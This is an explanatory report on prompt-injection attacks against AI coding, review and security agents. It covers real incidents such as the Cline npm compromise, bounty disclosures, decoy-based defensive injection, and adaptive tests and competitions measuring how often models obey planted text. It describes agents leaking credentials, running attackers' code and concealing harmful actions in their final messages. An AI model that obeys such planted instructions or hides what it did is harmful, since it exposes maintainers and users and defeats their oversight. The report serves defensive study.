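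The 71.4 per cent is not a general error rate for AgentDojo, because six of the ten attack tasks depended on things that exist only on a live runner. The simulator's designers also did not intend it for CI/CD. Isbarov and colleagues acknowledge this and expect a simulator with a realistic runner to do better.

Live testing can also show that an outsider couldn't use an attack, even if the agent follows the injected instructions. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suggest attacks, it proposed using a failing test's error message to mislead a repair agent. When they tried this from the repository owner's account, the agent moved a release label to unreviewed code in all five runs. From an outsider's fork, the workflow never started, because GitHub leaves out information that the workflow needs.

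### What the countermeasures cost

The researchers then tested protective changes to the workflows against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. They also gave each protected workflow five harmless review tasks to see how much the protection impaired normal reviews. They used the same models as in the original attacks, so the models were already known to be vulnerable.

| Change to the workflow | Harmless reviews completed, of 5 | Attacks that still worked, of 9 |
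|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Checkout step doesn't save the GitHub token | 5 | 6 |
| Agent loses risky tools such as the shell | 4 | 5 |
| Workflow removes Markdown files before the review | 4 | 3 |
| All three changes above | 4 | 2 |
| Agent reviews only trusted contributors' changes | 4 | 0 |
| All four changes above | 3 | 0 |
| Agent may advise but not merge | 4 | 9 |

Configuring the checkout step not to save the token takes one line and had no downside in these tests, so Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every project, with or without an AI agent. This setting doesn't protect the model provider's key, which the runner holds elsewhere. Removing shell access stopped the thefts in the test but had no effect on misleading reviews, which don't require a shell.

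Removing Markdown files, the format of CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and GEMINI.md, stopped every attack through a configuration file, but it also hid documentation that a reviewer may need. During the study, the providers added file types other than Markdown that can carry instructions, so a project that blocks a fixed list of types will miss new ones as the products change.

The filter on contributors scored perfectly because all nine attacks came from outsiders. Excluding outsiders is a serious drawback for an open-source project, since maintainers most want help with strangers' contributions. The filter also does nothing about a harmful configuration file that someone has already merged.

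The score understates the benefit of making agents advisory. All nine attacks counted as successes because the agent could still leak a credential or write a misleading review. But it could no longer merge code itself, which would matter a great deal if a maintainer then read the code. The figures for lost usefulness are also rough, because there were only five harmless tasks and one failed task separates most of the rows.

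### The first public cases

The first public examples were demonstrations. In August 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits showed that text hidden in an issue could lead GitHub Copilot's coding agent to put a backdoor in its proposed change after a maintainer assigned it the issue. That month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a series of flaws in coding agents, which Willison collected in *The Summer of Johann*. One of them, listed as CVE-2025-53773 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, let injected text make Copilot change its own settings so that it ran commands without asking the developer. These flaws were on developers' own machines and had no known victims.

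In December 2025 Rein Daelman of Aikido, a company that sells security scanning, described build-system workflows that put strangers' text into an agent's prompt and gave the agent powerful tools and credentials. Daelman reported in *PromptPwnd* that at least five Fortune 500 companies had such workflows. Aikido tested one from Google's Gemini CLI repository in a private copy with test credentials, and a malicious issue made the agent publish the credentials. Google fixed the flaw within four days of the report. According to CyberScoop, Daelman stressed that the problem was not confined to Gemini.

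By default, the Claude Code and Codex workflows run only for people with write access to the repository, and this restriction already blocked the simplest version of the attack. Projects that want an agent to answer bug reports from strangers have a reason to turn it off.

### An attack with victims: Cline

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a Claude agent that sorted new issues. They gave it a shell and let anyone with a GitHub account trigger it. In *Clinejection*, Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan, 2026) found that an instruction in an issue's title could make the agent run an attacker's code. In his copy of the repository, the agent, which used Claude Opus 4.5, complied in every attempt.

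The sorting job's GitHub token had narrow permissions, but the job shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. Code that ran in the sorting job could leave altered files in the cache for the publishing job to load. The publishing job held tokens that could release both the test version and the main product, which had been installed about five million times.

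This resembles the danger in the five-agent pipeline, except that the attack on Cline did not need to fool a second agent. A shared store of files connected the two jobs, although nobody had designed it as a handover.

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach the company. He received no substantive reply and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the AI workflows the same day, stopped using the cache in its publishing jobs and replaced its credentials. It later called its slow response unacceptable.

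While replacing its credentials, Cline deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line program, and left the exposed token active. On 17 February someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of the program, which also installed OpenClaw, the personal agent that Zhang and colleagues later studied in *AgentWorm*. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the right token.

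Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that StepSecurity, a firm that monitors build systems, counted roughly 4,000 downloads in those eight hours. Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Cline says that the release delivered no malicious code and that its editor extensions were not affected. Users still received software they hadn't asked for, and the intruder could have chosen something much more harmful.

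Khan could not tell whether the intruder got in through the AI agent, although he thought it the most obvious route. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the intrusion to a specific GitHub issue whose title contained a prompt injection. That makes Cline the clearest known case in which prompt injection in a build system led to an unauthorised public release.

The intrusion may have begun before Khan's article appeared. He found suspicious failures in Cline's nightly jobs from 31 January to 3 February, of a kind that his own public tool for testing such caches can cause. After the disclosure, Cline checked every release since December, found nothing wrong and told users they didn't need to do anything. That audit could show that nobody had yet misused the tokens, but it couldn't rule out that someone had copied them. Cline had also required a maintainer's approval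 for production releases, but anyone able to publish a package directly to npm could bypass that rule.

### Narrow fixes

In April 2026 Aonan Guan disclosed "Comment and Control", a set of attacks through pull-request titles, issues and comments. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that the attacks extracted credentials from three products, including Anthropic's tool for automated security reviews. The attacks on the Anthropic and Google products started automatically, while the attack on Copilot required someone to assign the attacker's issue to Copilot. All three vendors confirmed the flaws.

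Anthropic rated the flaw in its tool critical, paid Guan's team $100 and blocked one command that the attack had used. Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to the agent's instructions. GitHub paid $500 and called the problem a known limitation of the design. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's tool should still work in principle with different text, because the agent still had more tools than a reviewer needs, but he hadn't tried to bypass the fix fully.

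None of the three companies published an advisory or requested an entry in the vulnerability catalogue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Projects that had pinned an older version of one of these tools, a common precaution against bad updates, therefore had little reason to update it.

Further attacks soon followed narrow fixes. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, the security firm Novee presented flaws in workflows that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ran in their own repositories with default settings. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a GitHub issue could lead Claude Code to run an attacker's code and reveal credentials. Anthropic issued several patches before the flaw was catalogued as CVE-2026-54316. Expert Insights' *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*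 reports that after Anthropic removed the agent's shell, the researcher still extracted secrets through commands that needed no approval.

Google gave its flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and changed Gemini CLI's rules for what to trust when no person is present. The change went further than the warnings Google had added in the spring and broke some existing set-ups.

Of these cases, the flaw in OpenAI's repository most resembles a multi-agent hijack. Codex ran twice in the same working folder, and the second run had more privileges than the first. An attacker could get the first run to write instructions into AGENTS.md, which the second then loaded as trusted configuration. OpenAI separated the two runs into isolated jobs and documented the file as untrusted input. It had changed nothing after NVIDIA's report a year earlier, but in this case the file let an outsider's text pass from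 a less privileged run to a more privileged one.

### Attacks through developers' other tools

Two disclosures in the summer of 2026 concerned agents that work for a developer and draw on outside services. In June, Tenet Security described "agentjacking", an attack that uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. According to Tenet's researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), the attack works because Sentry accepts reports from anyone who has a project's submission address, and its connector for AI agents returns those reports as trusted output. An agent that a developer asks to investigate an error may therefore receive a stranger's instructions.

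In the CARI experiments, the attacker had to control the service that returned the error, but with Sentry, an attacker only has to send the service a false report.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports 2,388 exposed organisations and more than 100 agents that acted on injected content. Tenet breached nothing, so this was a demonstration rather than a criminal campaign. The larger figure covers organisations that an attacker could have reached, and does not show how many had an agent that would read the report and obey it. Tenet, like Aikido, sells protection against the problem it describes.

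*Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports on a flaw, disclosed in July, in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing code and builds. Hidden text there could make a developer's agent a classic confused deputy, leading it to fetch sensitive data with the developer's own permissions.

Newer models are still vulnerable to such attacks. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* demonstrated an attack on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8, and on Codex with GPT-5.5. Asking the agent to assess an outside library's code was enough to run the attacker's code on the user's machine. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 had resisted GitInject's configuration files, but that is weak evidence that later models will resist a different kind of attack.

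### How common are real attacks?

The number of vulnerable workflows is easier to estimate than the number of attacks. Wang and colleagues scanned 13,392 workflows that use AI agents, from 10,792 repositories, for places where a stranger's text could reach an agent and influence what the agent or a later step did. Their tool flagged 519 possible flaws, and they confirmed 496 as exploitable, 343 of them previously unknown. That is about one confirmed flaw for every 27 workflows. This count covers only the patterns the tool looks for, so the workflows could have other weaknesses.

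If the same proportion held elsewhere, many projects would be affected. GitInject found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that mention Anthropic's Claude Code workflow, 2,200 that mention OpenAI's and 1,600 that mention Google's. But some of these workflows may be inactive or closed to strangers, and the two studies selected their files differently, so multiplying the proportion by these counts would give a falsely precise estimate.

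There is much less evidence of actual attacks. Nakibly and Babo searched GitHub for hidden text and found only a few dozen attempts. Nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation of the flaws Novee found when it presented them in August, according to PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)*. Cline's is the only case described here with known victims.

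Successful attacks may be missing from this record. Cline's intruder published a package that anyone could inspect, but a thief who only copied a key would have left much less evidence. A company that discovered such a theft in a private repository might never announce it. Misleading reviews are even harder to detect, because an approved flaw looks like an ordinary mistake. The disclosures are biased in the other direction, toward overstating the problem, because researchers choose targets where they expect to find something and several work for firms that sell defenses.

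These cases show that text written by strangers can reach publishing credentials in real projects, including those of the companies that make the agents. They can't be used to estimate how many attacks happen each year or how likely a particular project is to suffer one. It is useful for the maintainers of the small library to check whether their own workflow has the features that made Cline's vulnerable: an agent that anyone can start, a shell, and a path from the agent's runner to the credentials that publish the software.

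## Why are security work and determined opponents harder to withstand?

After an incident like Cline's, maintainers might add a security agent to investigate suspicious reports and inspect packages before the coder installs them. Such an agent can catch real problems, but it is also a good target. Misleading text often fooled the one that Bowers and colleagues tested.

### The adversary writes what the agent reads

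A security agent can't protect itself by avoiding suspect material, because reading it is part of the job. A coding agent mostly reads its own project's files, where hostile text is uncommon.

*When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes the problem in reverse engineering, working out what a program does without its source code. AI assistants for this work read text that other tools extract from the program, such as names, messages and reconstructed code. Whoever wrote the program chose much of that text, so the tools can extract it perfectly and still pass an attacker's words to the model.

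Malware authors already use prompt injection to try to stop AI assistants from analysing their code. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* describes a Mac backdoor containing 38 fake system messages meant to make an AI assistant abandon or refuse the analysis. SentinelLABS attributes the backdoor with high confidence to a group of operations aligned with North Korea. According to Paganini (2026), conventional scanners did not yet detect the program in June 2026, so an AI assistant's refusal could have left it unexamined. We can infer the intent from the messages, but we can't tell from them how often such text works.

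Santos-Grueiro also cites a report by the security firm Socket on malicious software packages that contain text designed to mislead AI analysis. The maintainers' security agent would have to inspect packages of this kind.

### An instruction can look like a finding

An agent fixing a button has little reason to act on a strange command in a web page, but a security agent looks for strange commands and may mistake an attacker's instruction for what it was sent to find.

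Santos-Grueiro measured this with 20 small, harmless programs and two models. Each program had a clean version and an adversarial version with planted text, and both passed the same behavioural checks. When the program's text was mixed with the rest of the model's input, the models proposed the attacker's unsafe action in 35 of 40 adversarial cases and in none of the 40 clean ones. Presenting the text only as data, apart from the analyst's instructions, reduced the unsafe proposals to 15. A separate program that checked each request against fixed rules blocked all 15 and allowed all 40 of the analyst's legitimate requests.

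Planted text can also mislead a model without giving it any instructions. A program might contain a phrase suggesting that it steals passwords when it doesn't. If three analysis tools each report the phrase, the model may count one piece of text as three independent findings.

Santos-Grueiro tested this with three real tools on 16 more programs, again with two models. A check that counted supporting records accepted the false claim in all 32 draft reports that combined the tools' output. When the check first grouped records from the same source, it accepted none of the false claims and still accepted all 32 true ones. Santos-Grueiro also tried each tool alone on eight of the programs, and no false claim had enough support to pass. Adding tools therefore made a false claim look better supported, much as a second agent can confirm a hostile page by reading it again. Grouping requires a reliable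 record of where the evidence came from, which these synthetic programs had but a real investigation may lack.

Misleading comments in source code can also defeat AI vulnerability detectors, as Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) found in *ALIBI*.

### Powerful tools and orders to use them

Agents that test security need a shell and network access, often hold credentials, and are instructed to act on what they find. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives less protection here because running attack code against a target is part of the job.

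In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) studied these risks in CAI, an open-source framework for agents that find and exploit security flaws. In their scenario, a user asks an agent to test a server that an attacker controls. The agent fetches a page containing a planted instruction, mistakes the instruction for evidence of a vulnerability, and prepares to run a command that would give the attacker control of the user's machine. In the run that the paper describes step by step, the researchers stopped the agent before the final command. Rynning had discovered and reported the weakness, and Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, the company behind CAI.

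CAI already labelled fetched text as data. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning think the label led the agent to trust the content, although they didn't test this explanation separately.

They tried 14 variants of the attack ten times each with no protection in place, and 128 of the 140 attempts (91.4 per cent) succeeded. Success rates for the seven types of attack ranged from 70 to 100 per cent, and a successful attack took about 20 seconds on average. The paper also reports a success rate of 100 per cent because all 14 variants worked at least once, including one that failed in three of its ten attempts.

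The researchers then added a defence with four layers:

- An isolated, disposable environment limits what a hijacked agent can damage.
- A filter checks fetched content for signs of an attack and marks the rest as outside data.
- A check on new files stops the agent from saving certain kinds of suspicious script.
- Further checks, some of which use a model, examine the agent's input and the commands it is about to run.

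With all four layers in place, none of the 140 attempts succeeded, and the delay averaged about 12 milliseconds. But the researchers had designed the defence to stop these attacks, and some of the filters look for features of these particular attacks. The result shows that CAI can block known attacks, but only an adaptive test could show how it handles new ones.

The study also doesn't report results for each layer alone, so it's unclear how much of the protection came from the filter that stops an attack and how much from the container that limits the damage afterwards. The paper reports a false alarm rate below 0.1 per cent but doesn't describe the ordinary work used to measure it. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning themselves call the defence fragile, because new model abilities or changes to the system could open ways around it.

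### What contests between agents have tested

In a live contest, a defending agent has to work while an opponent is attacking. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a security training platform. Each team had one agent to attack and one to defend, both running Claude Sonnet 4. The teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes. The defending agent could log in to its own machine as administrator, while the attacking agent knew only the address of the other team's machine.

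| Result | Share of the 46 teams |
|---|---|
| Broke into the opponent's machine | 28.3% |
| Patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Patched a flaw and kept the service fully available | 23.9% |
| Patched a flaw, kept the service available and suffered no intrusion | 15.2% |

Defenders did significantly better than attackers only when any patch counted as success. Under the two stricter definitions, the difference from the attackers' 28.3 per cent success rate was not statistically significant. Balassone and colleagues see these results as evidence against the view that AI favours attackers. But the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two sides are equal, because the sample was small and every agent ran the same model. The clearer result is that more than half of the defenders that patched successfully failed to keep their service fully available.

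*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports similar results from similar contests between different models. Between 40 and 50 per cent of matches were ties, attackers rarely succeeded, and defenders frequently disrupted their own services.

Balassone and colleagues counted break-ins and patches, not attempts to mislead the other team's agents with planted text. Their contest therefore provides some evidence about how well agents defend a machine under pressure, but almost none about prompt injection.

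The same is true of the AI Cyber Challenge, a much larger competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the August 2025 final, in which seven automated systems spent about 143 hours finding and fixing flaws in open-source programs. The scored challenges contained 63 known vulnerabilities, most of them written by the organisers. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points against 219.4 for Trail of Bits, largely because its system kept running when others broke down. The finalists also found 25 previously unknown flaws and patched 12 of them.

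These systems worked under sheltered conditions. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes Team Atlanta's system, the competing systems could use the internet during the rounds only to reach approved model services and the resources needed to build their software. The organisers awarded points for proving flaws, patching them and judging reports correctly, but not for resisting planted instructions.

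Many fixes that looked right were wrong. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code the details of each crash and asked for a patch. Experts judged 20 of the 53 patches that passed every automatic check wrong. Some suppressed the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did in ways the tests didn't cover. Among the finalists, about 16 per cent of Team Atlanta's patches and 21 per cent of Trail of Bits's were incorrect.

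All the finalists' patching agents relied on crash reports. In an open-source project, a stranger can submit such a report with a false explanation of the crash. The explanation could steer the agent towards a kind of mistake that it already makes without an opponent and that automatic tests miss.

### When defenders plant the text

Defenders can use the same weakness against AI attackers. An attacking agent has to read the responses of the system it is trying to break into, so the system's owner can plant instructions in them. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) calls this defensive prompt injection. The paper's results matter to the maintainers because their own security agent is exposed to the same tactic whenever it probes a suspicious server.

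In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) built Mantis, which offers attackers decoy services with obvious weaknesses. When an agent exploits a decoy, Mantis adds an instruction to the decoy's response. One version sends the agent into an endless series of fake folders, which wastes its operator's money. The other makes the agent give the defender control of the operator's machine. Pasquini and colleagues found that instructions worked better when they seemed to help the agent towards its goal than when they told it to abandon that goal. Agents in the CAI study likewise mistook an injected instruction for progress in their work.

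The main tests used three attack agents, running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and three practice machines rated "very easy". The researchers chose easy machines because an agent that quickly finds a real flaw has less reason to try a decoy. Without Mantis, the agents broke in at least 90 per cent of the time in most set-ups; with it, they broke in less than 3 per cent of the time, and the defender achieved its aim in about 95 per cent of runs.

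Those models are now two years old. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) point out that developers increasingly train models to resist injected instructions. They also note that taking over an attacker's machine can amount to hacking back, which limits where defenders can use that tactic. Their own decoys need no injection. For example, a decoy might require a written explanation before it releases credentials, and the answer helps to identify the model that wrote it. On average, the system picked the right model out of 15 candidates 90 per cent of the time.

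*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that also uses deception but adds isolation. Before any attack, a model reads the application's source code and plans decoys for it. When a visitor touches a decoy or attacks a part of the application that the plan marks as risky, a fixed program redirects all the visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

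The researchers tested this against Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, a multi-agent attack framework that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July 2026.

| Attacker and tasks | Real system compromised, no defence | Real system compromised, with decoys and redirection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks used to design the defence | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 |
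| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

Only 31 of ARTEX's 40 runs against the defence on the first set of tasks were valid. ARTEX still broke into the isolated copy in 14 of those 40 tasks and in 12 of the 20 new ones, so the defence diverted many working attacks instead of stopping them. Each result comes from one run per task, and Roh and colleagues did not compare redirecting visitors with blocking them. The defence might also treat an attacker who changed address as a new visitor.

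ARTEX could be fooled even when it suspected a trap. Across all defended runs, including those with a second version of the defence, ARTEX reported a planted fake secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks. In five of those reports, it had correctly labelled something else as a decoy. Opus 4.8 never reported a fake secret in 80 defended runs.

More specific knowledge can greatly help an attacking agent. In *Rouxii* (2026), agents correctly identified decoy systems 19 per cent of the time with an ordinary prompt and 97 per cent when the prompt explained the telltale signs. Roh and colleagues had told their attackers only to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts. The two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but they suggest that a defence based on deception may work well until opponents learn to recognise it.

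### How repeated attempts add up

An attacker needs only one success. The calculation for the stranger's twenty bug reports works for any number of independent attempts. If each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

An attack that works 1 per cent of the time has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, because 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.634.

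| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

To keep the risk of at least one successful attack in 100 attempts below 5 per cent, a defence would have to stop about 99.95 per cent of them. No test of ordinary size can confirm a rate that high. None of CAI's 140 defended attempts succeeded, but even if they had been independent, that result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.6 per cent. At that rate, an attacker would have a 93 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

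Real attempts are not independent, so a project may be safer against repeated attacks than the formula suggests. Suppose an attack always works on 1 per cent of projects and never works on the rest. Repeating it 100 times against one randomly chosen project gives the attacker only a 1 per cent chance of success, because every attempt has the same result. Trying it once on each of 100 randomly chosen projects gives about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, so an attacker who doesn't care which project is compromised still has good odds.

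*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with 100. The formula for independent attempts at a constant 4.7 per cent gives about 38 per cent after ten and 99 per cent after 100, so real results can differ greatly from it.

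The gap suggests that some cases were much harder than others. Where the first ten attempts failed, the attacker succeeded within the next 90 in about 44 per cent of cases, or roughly 0.65 per cent per attempt. The model was therefore much more resistant in these cases than the average attack success rate implies, but with enough attempts the attacker still succeeded in most cases overall.

Attackers benefit from adapting, because each failed attempt can show them what to change. An attacker who rehearses on a private copy of the reviewer, as Alexopoulos and colleagues did, may send the maintainers only one pull request, so limiting submissions per account would do little to stop the attack.

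Maintainers can also respond to failed attempts, for example by blocking the account responsible, but only if the agent reports them. GPT-5.4 usually didn't report them in the tests by Guo and colleagues.

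## How well do trained models and input filters resist?

The number of attempts an attacker needs depends mostly on the model that reads the planted text and on any filter that screens the text first. Developers have tried to strengthen both by putting warnings in the prompt, marking off text from outside, training models to disregard instructions from the wrong source, and placing classifiers in front of the agent. These defenses don't limit what the agent can do, so they stop helping once the agent obeys the planted text.

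### What each method takes for granted

The easiest defence to add is a warning in the system instructions that fetched text may be hostile. The developer then relies on the model to give that warning more weight than a convincing instruction it reads later. Fu and colleagues found that a general warning did little to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5 against hostile error messages.

Other prompt-level defences rearrange the context. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model reads the request last. Both were designed on the assumption that an injection works by distracting the model from the user's task. But an error message that recommends a harmful repair doesn't distract a debugging agent, because the agent treats the repair as part of its task.

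OpenAI and other companies train their models on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks system instructions, user messages and tool results. StruQ, a method from 2024, puts the user's instruction and the data in separate slots and trains the model on examples where the correct answer ignores an instruction in the data. SecAlign shows the model two answers to the same poisoned input and trains it to prefer the one that does the user's task over the one that obeys the injection.

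These methods come close to the separate slots that Willison hoped for in 2022, but the same network still reads both slots and has only learned from examples to ignore instructions in one of them. The hierarchy also works only if the surrounding program labels each piece of text correctly. When He and colleagues attacked Codex, a stranger's instruction reached the subagent as a user message, and in GitInject one arrived as the owner's configuration file, so even a model that followed the hierarchy perfectly would have had reason to obey.

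A classifier is a separate, usually much smaller model that labels text as safe or unsafe before the agent reads it, or checks the agent's output afterwards. Its developers train it on ordinary prompts and known attacks. They assume that it can distinguish hostile text from harmless text without information about the agent's task.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

The main test of published defences is *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It tested twelve defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaking. Most had stopped nearly every attack in their designers' own tests.

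The designers had mostly tested their defences with fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose attack programs. Nasr and colleagues instead used programs that try a text against the defended model, score the result and use the score to improve the next text. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences by hand in an online competition.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
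|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify the text | Over 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Classifies the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time with a different request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

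Against stock attacks, Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching kept the success rate as low as 1 per cent, and Meta SecAlign reported 2 per cent. Those figures came from AgentDojo, the simulator that missed most of the attacks that worked on live GitHub workflows. The defences were tested on different benchmarks, so the table doesn't rank them.

Prompt sandwiching failed partly because attackers presented the harmful step as something the user's task required, so emphasizing the task more did not help. The trained models often followed text that imitated system-level instructions. Chawin Sitawarin, who helped design StruQ, was among the researchers who broke it.

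MELON and a tenth defence, Data Sentinel, rely on a test that the attacker isn't expected to know about. MELON runs the agent again with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the fetched text rather than the user. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspect text, and flags the text if the model doesn't return the key. Nasr and colleagues got past Data Sentinel in every case. The model then did the attacker's task with over 80 per cent accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

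These attackers had ample computing power, which a stranger filing a bug report would lack. Their search program also received the classifiers' confidence scores. A project wouldn't show a stranger those scores, but he could run some of the classifiers on his own computer, and the human participants worked with limited feedback. The automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time on a selected set of scenarios, and the human participants collectively succeeded on all of them.

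The test is strong evidence that none of these defences can stop a determined attacker by itself, but weaker evidence of how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks, although combining several classifiers didn't stop adaptive attacks.

### A competition with 271,588 attempts

A later contest tested whole models, most of them with whatever resistance their makers had trained into them. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran it with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models over three weeks, and 8,648 succeeded.

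Fifteen of the 41 scenarios involved coding. In these, the agent worked in a copy of a real open-source project or reviewed a pull request, and the conversation up to that point came from real coding sessions. Participants could write in one place that an outsider might control, such as a comment, a configuration file or the description of a pull request. The harmful goal resembled the agent's ordinary work. For example, participants might try to make an agent that was fixing a bug add a backdoor. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave no sign of it.

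Attacks succeeded in 2.51 per cent of attempts in the coding scenarios, 3.13 per cent where the agent operated a computer through its screen, and 4.82 per cent where it used other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding rate was lower because real transcripts resemble the data used in the models' safety training.

Across all three settings, the rate was 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8 for Kimi K2 and 8.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ability alone doesn't explain these differences. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored similarly on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and across all the models the link between that score and resistance was weak and not statistically significant. The developer's training methods seem to matter more.

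Meta's SecAlign-70B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), was also tested. Open-weight models generally resisted attacks less well than the Claude and GPT models, so SecAlign's training method didn't close the gap.

The conditions favoured the attackers in some ways. They saw the whole conversation before writing their attacks, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. Gray Swan also asked vendors to switch off any filters around their models, and most models ran with extended reasoning disabled. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. The rates don't cover attackers who respond to the agent over several turns, as the hostile service in the CARI experiments did.

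The rates were lower because attacks also had to be concealed to count as successful. The most resistant models took the harmful action in roughly 1 to 3 per cent of cases, but the final message concealed it in only about a quarter to a half of those. In an automated pipeline, there may be nobody reading that message, in which case the rate of harmful actions is more relevant.

### Which attacks worked on other models?

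Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two more. The attacks succeeded 53 per cent of the time against Qwen3 VL 235B, 45 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16 per cent against its successor Gemini 3 Pro, and 2.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5. These rates are higher than those in the competition because every replayed attack had already worked.

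Attacks that worked on a resistant model often worked on weaker ones too. The 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time against each of the other models, but none of the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who practises on a cheap open model would therefore make little progress against the strongest models, while an attack that beats a strong model probably works on many others.

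This matters for a pipeline whose maintainers use, say, an expensive model to write code and a cheap one to label new issues. An attack that works on the expensive model would very likely work on the cheap one too.

A family of 63 nearly identical submissions worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A classifier can learn to recognise text that attackers reuse like this, but it would be less useful against an attacker who writes new text for one project.

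### What the newest system cards report

Nasr and colleagues pointed out that image-recognition models became meaningfully more robust only when developers generated new attacks against the model during training, instead of relying on old ones. OpenAI now takes a similar approach to training with GPT-Red, an automated attacker.

According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect attacks, up from 96.23 per cent. The failure rate therefore fell about 18-fold, from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent. OpenAI also retired two older injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them.

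The 99.79 per cent figure is an average over single queries, so it doesn't show how many tasks would fail if an attacker could keep trying. It also isn't specific to coding. OpenAI measured it with GPT-Red, the kind of attacker it had used in training, so part of the gain may come from practice against it. For some of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI avoided this problem by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training.

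The tested models resisted direct attacks better than indirect ones. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol, another model in the family, resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attacks but only 97.13 per cent of indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks but more often when attacks came through tools and outside content. A coding pipeline mostly faces indirect attacks. If OpenAI used the same indirect test for both GPT-6 models, GPT-6 Sol failed about 14 times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

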